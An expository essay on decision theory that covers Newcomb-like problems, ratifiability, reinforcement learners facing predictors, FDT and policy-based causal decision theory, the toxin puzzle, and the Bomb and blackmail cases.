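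Let p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's credences that she predicted a purchase of box 1 or box 2, and p₀ the credence that she predicted no purchase. Box 1 contains money unless she predicted that the buyer would take it, so it is full with probability p₀ + p₂. Box 2 is full with probability p₀ + p₁. These two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. For that box, the expected gain is at least

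½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

CDT therefore recommends buying a box. But a box that someone buys is full only when the seller was wrong, which has a probability of 1/4. On average, buyers lose

$1 − ¼ × $3 = $0.25.

EDT recommends buying neither box. So do most other theories that favour one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist can say that the predictor offered two-boxers less money. That reply is less persuasive here, because every buyer could have declined to buy and lost nothing. After paying the dollar, the causal decision theorist even agrees with the seller, because the purchase is evidence that the box is empty.

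A second version turns the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. A buyer who follows CDT, and knows it, expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so paying the $0.20 looks better. Refusing both the cancellation and the boxes would have cost nothing. The buyer need not use CDT on Monday, since any theory that anticipates Tuesday's purchase will recommend paying to avoid it.

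The seller can profit even if she predicts only slightly better than chance. If she is right about which box the buyer takes with probability ½ + ε, she can replace the $3 with any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). For example, a seller who is right 55% of the time could use $2.10. The buyer then expects to gain at least 5 cents from one of the boxes but loses 5.5 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer think that most people are at least this predictable. They cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that, by October 2020, had reportedly won 61% more often than it had lost over about 2.2 million rounds.

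Neal asks whether anyone could really set up the Adversarial Offer, but does not answer. It seems most clearly possible when the buyer is a deterministic program with published source code. If no such program can follow CDT, the theory offers no guidance for a large class of possible agents.

### What randomising changes

No pure choice in this game is ratifiable. A buyer who expects to take box 1 should prefer box 2, and vice versa. A buyer who expects to take neither should think both are full, and so should prefer to take one. If the buyer can toss a coin that the seller can't predict, taking each box half the time is ratifiable. The box the coin selects is then full half the time, so the buyer gains 50 cents on average.

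Orthodox CDT doesn't require the coin, though. A causal decision theorist never strictly prefers randomising, and is willing to do it only when the boxes seem equally good. The seller can exploit one who breaks ties alphabetically as easily as before. The same is true of one who slightly prefers one box, and the seller can create that preference by always adding a cent to box 1. Under a rule that permits only ratifiable policies, the buyer should respond to the extra cent by taking box 1 with probability 3.01/6, about 0.502, which makes the two boxes equally attractive.

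The seller can also respond to randomising by leaving both boxes empty if she predicts that the buyer will use a coin. Buying then looks bad if the buyer expects to randomise, while both boxes look full if the buyer expects not to buy. No policy is ratifiable. But the seller can no longer rely on making a sale. If the buyer's credence that she predicted randomising is e, the box more likely to be full has a probability of at least (1 − e)/2 of being full, so buying is guaranteed to look profitable only when e is below 1/3.

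Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore suggest that the seller empty the boxes if she sees the buyer toss the coin. Randomising then *causes* a loss, so CDT rejects it, and the buyer faces the original offer again.

The seller who predicts randomising responds discontinuously, like the predictors that Arntzenius sets aside. Making her response continuous restores a resting point, but one that may be hard to maintain. Let r be the buyer's total chance of buying, split evenly between the boxes. Suppose that for r up to 1/1,000 the seller overlooks the randomising with probability 1 − 1,000r, in which case she expects no purchase and fills both boxes. The expected gain from buying is zero when 3(1 − 1,000r) = 1, which gives r = 1/1,500. At r = 1/1,000, both boxes are certain to be empty. Continuous physical laws may guarantee such a resting point, but they don't guarantee that an agent can hold its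 credences steady enough to stay there.

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, replies to Oesterheld and Conitzer that CDT should use the agent's credences at the time of choice instead of those it had before deliberating. Buying box 1 is then never rational, since anyone about to buy it expects it to be empty. The buyer should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the indecision will end, the buyer profits on average and has no reason to pay $0.20 on Monday.

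If the buyer can foresee it, Schwarz says, no stable state exists. Schwarz, unlike Skyrms, doesn't value indecision by averaging the values of the acts. When the buyer is evenly split between the boxes, each box is full with probability 1/2 and looks worth 50 cents, so the average is also 50 cents. But she will end up with a box that the seller probably foresaw, so indecision is really worth −25 cents, and either box looks better. Schwarz finds it plausible that not buying is still the best response, but would also understand someone who thought rationality gives no guidance here.

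Two other repairs change what the agent evaluates. A causal decision theorist could follow the plan it would have committed to on Monday. This avoids the $0.20 fee, because planning to refuse both offers is clearly better than planning to pay. But the agent still buys on Tuesday, because the seller made her prediction on Sunday and no later plan can affect it.

The other repair is to use several probability distributions and judge each act by its lowest expected payoff under any of them. Suppose that under one distribution box 1 is full with probability 1/4, and under another, box 2 is full with probability 1/4. Buying either box then has a worst-case expected loss of 25 cents, so the buyer declines. The same rule still recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is $1,000 better under every distribution. It therefore preserves the causal theorist's central argument, but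 it requires giving up a single set of credences.

### Learners that assign values to acts

A learner can repeat the same pattern over thousands of rounds without deliberating. Bell and colleagues study value-based reinforcement learning, in which a program estimates the future reward from each act in each situation and favours acts with high estimates. In their environments, called "Newcomblike decision processes", the rewards and the transitions between situations can depend on the program's policy as well as its act.

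A ratifiable policy exists when this dependence is continuous. The proof applies Kakutani's theorem to the function that maps each policy to the set of policies using only the acts that are best given that policy. Bell and colleagues expect the dependence to be continuous in many realistic cases, since an environment may have to estimate the program's probabilities by sampling.

Their theorem that such learners can settle only on ratifiable policies applies to the situations that a learner keeps meeting. It assumes that if the learner's policy converges, its estimates become accurate, and that the probability that it takes an act with nearly the highest estimate tends to 1. If the policy kept giving an inferior act a lasting probability, the learner would eventually estimate that act to be worse and move away from the policy.

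In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds 10 with probability p, where p is the probability that the learner takes one box. One-boxing earns 10p on average and two-boxing earns 10p + 5, so a learner that settles must settle on two-boxing. It then earns 5 per round instead of the 10 it would earn by always one-boxing.

The loss can be much larger. In another of their examples, two acts both pay −100(p − ½)², where p is the probability of taking the first act, and the first act pays an extra 1. The best policy is p = 0.505, worth about 0.50. But the first act is better by 1 whatever the policy is, so the only ratifiable policy is to take it every time, which is worth −24.

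These results assume that the learner keeps trying every act. If its estimates are accurate only for acts it takes infinitely often, a weaker condition applies, which requires only that the acts it keeps taking be equally good. Every pure policy meets this condition, including one-boxing. A learner that stopped trying two-boxing early enough could therefore keep one-boxing and earn more than one that explored thoroughly.

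### When learning doesn't settle

Some learners can't converge even when the only ratifiable policy is also the best one. An "epsilon-greedy" learner takes the act with the highest estimated value with probability 1 − ε and otherwise tries another at random. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with equal probability, which this learner can't do when ε is small. It favours one city until the other has the higher estimated value, then switches.

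The learner may still spend half of its days in each city over the long run, but Death responds to its current policy, not its long-run average. With ε = 0.01, the learner's expected reward on any day is 20 × 0.01 × 0.99, about 0.2, compared with 5 if it chose each city with equal probability. Bell and colleagues prove that in problems with a single situation, if a learner's policy becomes nearly deterministic and the frequencies of its acts converge, all the acts with a positive long-run frequency must be equally good when played every time. This holds in Damascus because always going to one city is as fatal as always going to the other.

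A "softmax" learner can mix, taking each act with probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is its estimate of that act's value and β is a "temperature" that falls over time. Bell and colleagues test it on an asymmetric version of Death in Damascus, in which the learner gets 5 instead of 0 if Death finds it in Aleppo. If x is the probability of going to Aleppo, going there is worth 10 − 5x and going to Damascus is worth 10x. The two values are equal at x = 2/3, which is the only ratifiable policy and also the best, with a value of about 6.67.

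In the experiment, the temperature after n rounds was n^(−α), so a larger α meant faster cooling. The researchers ran the learner at least 20,000 times for each α, with 5,000 rounds per run, and counted a run as successful if its final estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5. The learner reliably found the mixture when the temperature fell slowly enough, so the outcome depended on the speed of adjustment, as it does in deliberation.

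Slow cooling doesn't always make a learner's policy converge. Bell and colleagues construct a "Repellor Problem" with three acts in a cycle. Each act's reward is the probability of the next act, plus a bonus proportional to the act's own probability. The bonus is available only when all three probabilities are above 1/4. An even three-way split is the only ratifiable policy. But near that split, the bonus is larger for whichever act the learner already takes slightly more often, so the learner takes that act more often still. They prove that the policy of a softmax learner whose temperature falls to zero almost surely never converges in this problem.

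Bell and colleagues also ran learners on rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who chooses acts with the learner's own probabilities. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. In five runs with each type of learner, neither the softmax nor the epsilon-greedy learners appeared to settle, and the epsilon-greedy learners stayed with each act for longer and longer. Bell and colleagues conjecture that slow-cooling softmax learners never converge in this game.

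Failing to converge helps the learner in this game, because cycling keeps it away from the worst available policy. Similar cycling ruins the traveller in Damascus. With probabilities a, b and c for the three acts, the expected reward is −9(ab + bc + ca). The even split, which is the only ratifiable policy, gives −3, the lowest possible value. Always playing rock leads to a draw every round, worth 0. An epsilon-greedy learner with ε = 0.01 that spends long periods on one act expects about −0.09 per round during them.

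### Learners that assign values to policies

Bell and colleagues write that their learner "selects policies but assigns values to actions". They contrast it with learners from earlier work that record how well each whole policy has done. Those learners converge to the best of the policies they consider, so they learn to one-box. Bell and colleagues also mention methods that learn to predict expected reward as a function of the policy. These methods would in principle avoid the failures they describe, but they leave open how practical the methods are.

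*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* builds an agent that assigns values to policies. Infra-Bayesianism is a decision theory for agents whose models of the world may all be wrong. An ordinary Bayesian agent gives every model a probability and averages over them, while an infra-Bayesian agent may leave some models without probabilities and consider only the worst of them. For each policy in a list of candidates, the paper's agent finds the lowest expected reward across those models. It adopts the policy whose lowest expected reward is highest and draws its act from that policy.

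The paper's version of Newcomb's problem has 1 in the transparent box and 10 or nothing in the opaque one. A predictor with accuracy α, between 0.5 and 1, reads p and predicts one-boxing with probability

F(p) = (2α − 1)p + (1 − α).

The expected reward is

U(p) = 10F(p) + (1 − p) = 11 − 10α + (20α − 11)p.

The slope changes sign at α = 0.55, the threshold for one-boxing, where every policy is worth 5.5. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent found the best policy on both sides of this threshold.

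The agent's pessimism doesn't contribute to this success. The agent knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it has nothing to learn and only one model to consider, and its worst case is the ordinary expected value. An ordinary Bayesian agent that compared the same policies using the same F would make the same choice. The result therefore supports evaluating policies, but it isn't evidence for worst-case reasoning in predictor games.

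The same applies to both versions of Death in Damascus and to the coordination game, the other games on which the paper reports optimal behaviour. In the coordination game, comparing policies selects *a* directly, whereas a learner that values acts may settle on *b*. The agent can choose a mixed policy only if that policy is on its list. If the list gives probabilities in steps of 0.1, for example, the best available policy in the asymmetric Damascus problem is to go to Aleppo with probability 0.7, which is worth 6.65 instead of the optimal 6.67.

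| Agent | What it assigns values to | Where it can settle | Newcomb reward at α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skyrms's deliberator | Acts, given its current credences | Ratifiable states | 2 |
| Value-based learner that keeps exploring | Acts, given its current policy | Ratifiable policies, if any | 2 |
| Learner that records the results of whole policies | Policies | The best policy it considers | 9 |
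| Infra-Bayesian agent | Policies, by their worst case | The candidate with the best worst case | 9 |

Worst-case reasoning does matter in the paper's other experiments, in which nobody predicts the agent. In one, the agent chooses between two arms that give a reward of 1 or 0. It knows only that the first arm gives 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities may change every round, and the agent knows this too. It always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. A Bayesian agent's choice depends on its prior, although a uniform prior would lead it to the same arm.

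In another experiment, one arm gives a reward more often than the other, but in "risky" worlds that arm occasionally gives a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to the world being risky. The paper measures each agent's regret, the total shortfall from the expected reward of an agent with full knowledge, and compares the infra-Bayesian agent's regret with that of a Bayesian agent that always takes the act with the highest expected reward.

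| Share of worlds that are risky | Bayesian's prior for a risky world | Bayesian's median regret | Infra-Bayesian's median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 609.6 | 9.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.4 | 39.6 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the disaster a badly wrong prior would cause, but this protection makes it do worse when the world is usually safe.

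## Whether a policy can be chosen when the time to act has come

A learner that plays the same game thousands of times can record how well whole policies do and settle on the best. An agent who meets a predictor only once has no such record, and the predictor has usually made its prediction before the agent acts. The agent may agree that a policy was the best one to have and still ask why it should now do what that policy prescribes.

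### The toxin puzzle

In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka published a puzzle that separates the value of intending to do something from the value of doing it. A billionaire shows a man a vial of toxin that would make him painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire will pay him $1,000,000 if, at midnight, he intends to drink it the following afternoon. A brain scanner will detect whether he has that intention, and if he does, he will have the money by morning, hours before he is due to drink. He needn't drink the toxin to keep the money. The rules forbid side bets, hypnosis and anything else that would give him a separate reason to drink.

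Suppose that a day of illness is as bad for him as losing $10,000.

| | Drinks | Doesn't drink |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to drink | $990,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Didn't intend to drink | −$10,000 | $0 |

Intending to drink earns him $1,000,000 even if he doesn't drink, and drinking would cost him $10,000 regardless of what he intended. It would be best to intend to drink and then not do it. But at midnight he can already see that he will have no reason to drink in the afternoon, and Kavka concluded that he therefore can't form the intention. On this view, people need a reason to perform an act in order to intend it, even when the intention itself would be rewarded.

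If Kavka is right, a clear-headed man can reach only two of the four results. He gets nothing if he regards drinking as irrational, and $990,000 if he would actually drink. The dispute is over whether it is rational for him to drink once the money is in the bank.

### Dispositions, resolutions and binding

David Gauthier argued in 1986 that a disposition is rational if an agent can expect to do at least as well with it as with any other, and that acting on a rational disposition is also rational. Being disposed to drink is worth $990,000 and being disposed to refuse is worth nothing, so by this argument the man should drink. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, restates the idea in terms of plans. If following a plan maximised expected utility at some earlier time, the agent should perform each of its acts when the time comes.

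Gauthier later adopted a weaker test, under which carrying out a plan is rational only if the agent ends up better off than if it had never committed to the plan. Drinking the toxin passes, because without the plan the man would have got nothing. So does the hitchhiker's payment to the driver. But if an agent has made a threat and it has failed, carrying it out leaves the agent worse off than never having made it, so under this test the agent should back down. Greene objects that the revised theory does badly in predictor games that involve threats. Paying in counterfactual mugging also fails the test, since an agent who pays $100 after tails is worse off than one who never had such a plan.

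Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser" acts on resolutions it has actually made. When it sees that a plan is best, it resolves to follow the plan and later carries it out because of that resolve. On McClennen's account, rationality is "a positive capacity, not a liability". The resolute chooser can drink the toxin because it hears of the offer before midnight, in time to resolve to drink it. But Newcomb's agent usually learns of the game only when the boxes are on the table, so it has resolved nothing, and McClennen's theory then recommends taking both boxes.

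Christopher Meacham's proposal doesn't require advance notice of the decision, because it asks what the agent *would* have bound itself to do. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne had suggested that some bad results of causal reasoning only reflect an agent's inability to bind itself, and so don't count against causal decision theory. Meacham replied that it still counts against a theory if its followers act differently from how they would have bound themselves to act. Under his "cohesive" theory, an agent picks a comprehensive strategy, which prescribes an act for every decision problem. It picks the one with the highest expected utility under its initial credences, the ones it should have had before seeing any evidence.

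Meacham leaves open whether to judge strategies by their effects or as evidence. If the agent judges them by their effects, Greene points out, the best strategy for Newcomb's problem depends on whether the agent is located before or after the prediction, which an agent without evidence doesn't know. Let λ be its credence that it is located before the prediction. Against a nearly perfect predictor, one-boxing is ahead by

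999,000λ − 1,000(1 − λ) = 1,000,000λ − 1,000,

so the agent should take one box only if λ is above 0.001. Suppose it will live for fifty years and thinks it equally likely to be at any day of that life. It then takes both boxes if the predictor examines it in about the first 18 days, and one box if the predictor does so later. Nothing in Newcomb's problem makes the eighteenth day special, and Greene doubts that anyone could specify such credences at all.

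### The causalist reply

James Joyce's defence of two-boxing implies that these proposals address a different question from the one the agent faces. Barnett sets out Joyce's argument in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* before rejecting its conclusion. Joyce accepts that people already facing the boxes may wish they had become one-boxers in time, but he argues that they can now choose only between acts, and that two-boxing is the better act. On his view, comparing rich one-boxers with poor two-boxers means comparing people who had different options.

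MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, generalises this reply into what he calls global causal decision theory, which assesses acts, dispositions, characters and anything else by their effects. If the man in the toxin puzzle is disposed to drink, he has the right disposition but performs the wrong act when he drinks. MacAskill sees no contradiction in this, because one verdict is about the disposition and the other is about the act. Similarly, a consequentialist may do more good by becoming someone who keeps promises without calculating, even if some of those promises would be better broken.

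Under global causal decision theory, the best disposition to have is the one Gauthier favours, but an act isn't rational just because it comes from that disposition. This position is consistent but hard to follow in practice, because a man who accepts that drinking would be irrational, and who acts on his judgements about what is rational, doesn't have the disposition that is best according to the theory.

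### Testing theories by their results

Greene thinks that one can reason causally and still favour one-boxing. A drug trial varies the drug, holds everything else fixed and counts recoveries. A thought experiment about decisions can likewise vary either the act or the theory by which the agent decides. If we vary the act and hold the prediction fixed, two-boxing yields $1,000 more. If we vary the theory, the prediction changes too, and agents whose theory recommends one-boxing do far better. Greene prefers the second experiment because, once we have equalised agents' abilities, beliefs and luck, it would be odd for their rationality to make them do worse.

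Some environments penalise a theory whatever its merits. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, imagines someone who gives followers of FDT only bad options and causal decision theorists excellent ones. Greene excludes payoffs that depend on the theory itself and not on the acts it recommends, just as a drug trial would exclude a case where someone poisons all the patients who took the drug. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that Newcomb's problem is fair because anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box, however they arrive at that choice.

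Schwarz replies that no neutral definition of fairness favours FDT. A causal decision theorist can call Newcomb's problem unfair because the payoff depends on box contents that the agent can't affect. We need to know what the agent controls before we can decide which trials are fair.

### One function or one cause

An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of it to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048, the other will too, although neither affects the other. The agent therefore considers only scenarios in which the prediction matches its act, apart from the predictor's occasional errors, and it takes one box.

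FDT ignores correlations in which nothing models the agent's decision. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, but smoking itself does no harm. EDT in its standard form advises against smoking, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. FDT and CDT both recommend smoking to anyone who enjoys it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a causal decision theorist the chance to make a binding commitment to take one box in Newcomb's problem, before the prediction is made, and another never to smoke. The causal decision theorist would gladly accept the first offer and refuse the second, so Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem differ even by causal standards.

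FDT and EDT also give different recommendations in some games that do have a predictor. Suppose a house has a 1% chance of termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the house has termites, and sends the owner a letter asking for $1,000 in just two cases: if the house has no termites and the owner will pay, or if it has termites and the owner won't. EDT recommends paying, because payment would prove that the house has no termites. But paying doesn't keep termites away. An owner who would pay loses $10,990 on average and one who would refuse loses $10,000, so FDT recommends refusing.

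The weak point of FDT is that it requires the agent to suppose that the function returns "two boxes" even if it in fact returns "one box", which is mathematically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares leave open how to work out what would follow from such a supposition. Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who takes two boxes, which is at least possible.

Wolfgang Spohn's causal argument for one-boxing takes roughly that route. He treats the agent's decision as an event that causes both the act and the prediction. He then replaces the decision in the causal diagram with an arrow from the act to the prediction. The arrow represents their common cause rather than backward causation, which Spohn doesn't believe in. In the simplified diagram, taking one box makes the million more likely, so a causal decision theorist should take one box.

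### Intervening on the policy

Barnett proposes a policy-based causal decision theory (PCDT) and believes that it is equivalent to Spohn's. It uses causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. To find what an event would bring about, we set its variable to the chosen value, cut the arrows that lead into it and follow the arrows that lead out. In Barnett's graph of Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the agent's policy to its act and another from the policy to the prediction. CDT intervenes on the act, which leaves the prediction unchanged. PCDT intervenes on the policy, so the value of an act a is

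EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(policy = "do a in this problem")) u(o),

summed over the outcomes o, where "do" marks an intervention. For Newcomb's problem, this gives the same values as EDT does, so PCDT recommends one box. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion influences the policy, but the intervention cuts that arrow, so PCDT recommends smoking.

Barnett answers three objections to selecting policies. One is that agents have policies but don't choose them. Barnett replies that a policy is only a collection of pairs, each joining a decision problem to an act, so an agent who can freely choose the act in the current problem can also choose between policies that assign different acts to it. Barnett admits that a causal theorist can grant this and still deny that the effects of having had a different policy matter to the decision.

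Another objection is that asking what it would be like to have a different policy changes the problem. Barnett points out that PCDT still ranks the acts available in the original problem and only calculates their values differently. That answers the charge that PCDT changes the options, but Joyce objects to the values, because PCDT includes a million in the value of one-boxing and he thinks the act can't bring that million about.

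The third objection is that PCDT implies implausible principles about commitment. It isn't always rational to act as if one had made every commitment that would have been wise. Suppose a gym membership costs $600, is worth $550 to a woman, and comes with a $100 discount if she registered last year. The best plan was to register and then join, for a gain of $50, but she can't remember whether she registered. If she did so with probability p, joining is now worth

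50p − 50(1 − p) = 100p − 50,

so she should join only if p is above one half. Following last year's best plan would mean joining whatever p is. Barnett avoids this by letting policies differ only in the act under decision, so that p stays fixed. The justification offered is that someone who is really unsure what she did can't count it as part of a policy she controls. But Newcomb's agent is equally unsure what the predictor did. What separates the two cases is the causal graph, which has an arrow from the current policy to the prediction and none to the registration.

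The third objection also covers cases where irrationality seems to help. In an example from Parfit, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so threats stop working on him. Parfit held that taking the drug was rational but that the man's actions under its influence were not. By Barnett's standard, both are rational because both belong to the best policy. The man still needs the drug because the robber isn't a predictor and has no other way to see the man's policy.

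### The choice of vantage point

Under PCDT, a policy must be a physical thing that exists at a certain time. In a deterministic universe, the initial state of the world settles the agent's policy, but it would be absurd to let the agent intervene there. Barnett therefore identifies the policy with the earliest physical system that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure, which for an artificial agent is its original source code. Barnett disputes Soares and Fallenstein's claim that choosing policies by their causal effects leads an agent to give in to a blackmailer who has copied its original code. The copy is an effect of that code, so a PCDT agent treats the blackmailer's prediction as an effect of its policy and refuses to pay.

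The same rule can make PCDT treat identical agents differently. Suppose two students each build an agent to play a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each agent $1,000,000 and mutual defection pays each $1,000. If both students copied an exact algorithm from a professor's whiteboard, the writing on the board is the policy of both agents, so PCDT cooperates. If the professor only told them to use their favourite decision theory and they happened to write the same program, each policy began with a different student, so PCDT defects and each agent gets $1,000. FDT cooperates in both cases because the agents compute the same function. Barnett accepts the difference, but the defection will trouble anyone who favours cooperation because identical reasoners reach identical conclusions.

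"Ex ante" is also ambiguous because it doesn't specify when the policy is judged. A causal theorist judging a policy in advance counts only what adopting it at that moment would cause, so the verdict depends on whether the predictor has already made the prediction. If the predictor reads DNA at birth, adopting a one-boxing policy at any later time is no use, because it can't affect the prediction.

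| Approach | When it judges the policy or act | Prediction made yesterday, without warning | Prediction from DNA read at birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | At the time of the act | Two boxes | Two boxes |
| McClennen's resolute choice | When the agent made a resolution | Two boxes | Two boxes |
| Meacham's theory, read causally | Before any evidence | One box if λ is above 0.001 | Two boxes, since λ is close to 0 |
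| Greene's success-first view, read causally | When the agent can adopt a decision theory | One box | Two boxes |
| PCDT | When a physical system first implements the procedure | One box | Two boxes, unless DNA implements the procedure |
| Policy selection using F | At no particular time | One box | One box, if F varies with the policy |

Greene accepts this limit. If the predictor made its prediction before the agent was born, then an experiment that let the prediction vary would test whatever produced the agent, not the agent's decision theory. For PCDT, the answer depends on whether DNA implements a decision procedure or only influences one. Barnett admits that the line between the two looks "worryingly arbitrary". For example, if a smoking lesion counted as part of the policy, then under PCDT the agent should not smoke.

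Policy selection with the dependence function F does not require specifying when the policy is chosen, because F already specifies how the prediction varies with the policy. The causal theorist's objection is then to using that F to evaluate a choice made after the prediction.

### The Bomb case

PCDT also ignores anything the agent observes after the time at which it places the policy. In Barnett's version of counterfactual mugging, where the price is $5 and the prize is $1,000,000, this makes paying worth $499,997.50 even after the coin has landed tails. Barnett finds no compelling argument for paying in that case alone, and defends the rule by pointing to its success with the hitchhiker, who can make a promise the driver trusts.

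MacAskill's Bomb case shows how much this can require of an agent. The agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right costs $100. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent slowly to death if the agent takes that box. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted the agent would take Right. She is wrong once in 10²⁴ cases. Her note says she predicted Right and put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

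CDT and EDT recommend Right. FDT recommends Left because if the agent's procedure led to Left, the simulated agent would have taken Left too and there would be no bomb. Suppose the agent considers death from the bomb as bad as losing $10 million. A policy of taking Left even on seeing the bomb then has an expected cost of 10⁻¹⁷ dollars, while a policy of taking Right costs $100. Left is the better policy as long as the predictor errs less than about once in 100,000 cases. But an agent who has already seen the bomb will die if they take Left, and could avoid this by paying $100 to take Right.

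MacAskill concludes that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who knows for certain what each act would bring should choose the act with the best outcome. The principle is attractive, but it forbids the hitchhiker to pay once he is safely in town. It can also lose an agent money in small bets. Suppose a predictor offers a bet on a fair coin, in which the agent would win $2 or lose $1. The predictor pays out only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after losing. An agent who would pay gains 50 cents per bet on average, while an agent who follows Guaranteed Payoffs never wins anything because it wouldn't pay after losing.

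Abram Demski, who had commented on a draft of MacAskill's essay, replied that taking Left is optimal under the probabilities given in the problem. In his view, anyone who poses a decision problem should be able to say how agents get into it, and we should judge agents by how they do over that whole process. Agents who would take Left almost always find the box empty and pay no fee.

MacAskill objected that judging choices by prior probabilities would require a person who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but has since discovered a preference for hummus, to choose avocado. Demski answered that a policy can prescribe different acts for different observations, and that "eat whichever you turn out to prefer" is the best policy even when judged by the prior. This answer seems right, because policy selection departs from ordinary updating only when something else depends on what the agent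 would do after a different observation, or after the same one in another place.

Another reader asked what the simulated agent sees. If it sees no bomb, the best policy is to take Left when it is empty and Right when it holds a bomb. The simulated agent takes Left, so the predictor normally leaves the bomb out. If the predictor errs, the real agent sees the bomb and pays $100. Policy selection therefore recommends the same choice as common sense. The two conflict only if the simulated agent also sees a bomb, and then, for an agent who would take Left, almost every sighting of a bomb happens in the simulation. MacAskill's agent is certain of its situation, but a faithful simulation of it would be equally certain, and wrong. An agent who cares about the real agent's fate then has a reason to take Left, whereas one who cares only about what happens to itself, real or simulated, may still prefer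 Right.

Schwarz makes a similar objection to FDT with a milder case. A blackmailer who is extremely good at predicting people demands $1 from someone whom exposure would ruin. The victim will never be in such a position again. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay, and dismisses the reply that people who refuse rarely face blackmail: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." Policy selection sometimes agrees with Schwarz that the victim should pay. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, refusing is the better policy only when the blackmailer wrongly targets fewer than about one refuser in a million.

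Schwarz thinks that whether FDT agents do better depends on how one measures success. Those who pay do better among people who have received the demand, but those who would refuse may do better across a whole population because they receive fewer demands. Schwarz agrees that an engineer designing an agent for a long life should consider the population-wide comparison, but thinks a test of decision theories should compare results in given problems, however the problems arose.

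Schwarz also argues that an agent who follows FDT considers more than their own policy. In his example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, the man would probably not exist, so under FDT he should have children and be miserable. PCDT avoids this result as long as the father's decision isn't an effect of the son's policy.

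### Threats and commitments

A 2026 defence of FDT argues that cases like Bomb belong to game theory. Some predictors forecast only what the agent will do, but others forecast what the agent would do in a situation that may never arise, such as after seeing a bomb. The second kind behaves like a player responding to an opponent's strategy. Suppose a criminal can encrypt a company's data and demand $100 to restore it. If the company refuses, it suffers a large loss, but the criminal has wasted the effort and risks arrest. The criminal therefore attacks only companies that seem likely to pay. A company that always refuses is almost never a target, but it loses its data if the criminal misjudges it. The defence treats both that loss and the death in Bomb as the downside of a successful commitment.

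Unlike MacAskill's predictor, the criminal has a motive for sparing companies that refuse, but this difference doesn't change the agent's payoffs. A greater difficulty for the company that refuses is subgame perfection, a standard requirement in game theory that excludes strategies a player would have reason to abandon when the time came to carry them out. Refusing to pay meets this requirement if the company can first bind itself in a way the criminal sees. Joyce and Gauthier disagree about whether having a predictable policy counts as binding oneself. The conclusion of the 2026 argument is that critics judge the unlucky branch while defenders judge the policy, and that the word "rational" doesn't settle who is right.

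*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) keeps the recommendations of policy selection but explains them by a consideration separate from decision theory, something like cooperating with one's past self. This suits the toxin puzzle, where the man who drinks is carrying out a plan he made at midnight. It is less natural when the agent's past self had never heard of the predictor and so made no plan. The agent can then only honour a plan it would have made, as in Meacham's theory.

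Schwarz would rather change what agents want than how they choose. A causal decision theorist who would rather see a blackmailer ruined than pay has an ordinary reason to refuse. Preferences can also lead twins to cooperate. Suppose two prisoners get five years each if both confess and one year each if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. For a prisoner who cares about her twin's years as much as her own, what matters is the total. It is ten years if she confesses, whatever her twin does, and either two or ten if she stays silent, so silence is never worse. Such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks that choices like this practically never arise in a world like ours.

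## Reasoning about one's own choice

To select a policy, an agent has to compare what would happen under several policies, although it will only ever have one. An analyst outside the game can make this comparison with the dependence function F by setting p to 0, 0.5 and 1 in turn and calculating the payoffs. The agent inside the game can't replace itself with a different agent. If it is a deterministic program, its code already determines its output, and if it can read that code, it may find out what it will do before it has finished deciding.

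### Predicting an act while deciding on it

Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that an agent should assign no probabilities to the acts it is choosing between. In Levi's phrase, deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes this strong thesis from the weak thesis that a deliberating agent cannot be certain of what it will do.

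In Spohn's argument, a woman values tea $5 more than coffee, and someone offers her a bet that she will drink coffee. If the bet costs $90 and pays $96, she can gain $6 by drinking coffee, so she accepts. If it costs $1 and pays $5, she can gain only $4, so she refuses and drinks tea. Yet the bet she refuses has much better odds. It is favourable if the probability of her drinking coffee is above 0.2, while the bet she accepts requires a probability above about 0.94. Her choices depend on the size of the gain and not on the odds, so no probability of her drinking coffee explains them.

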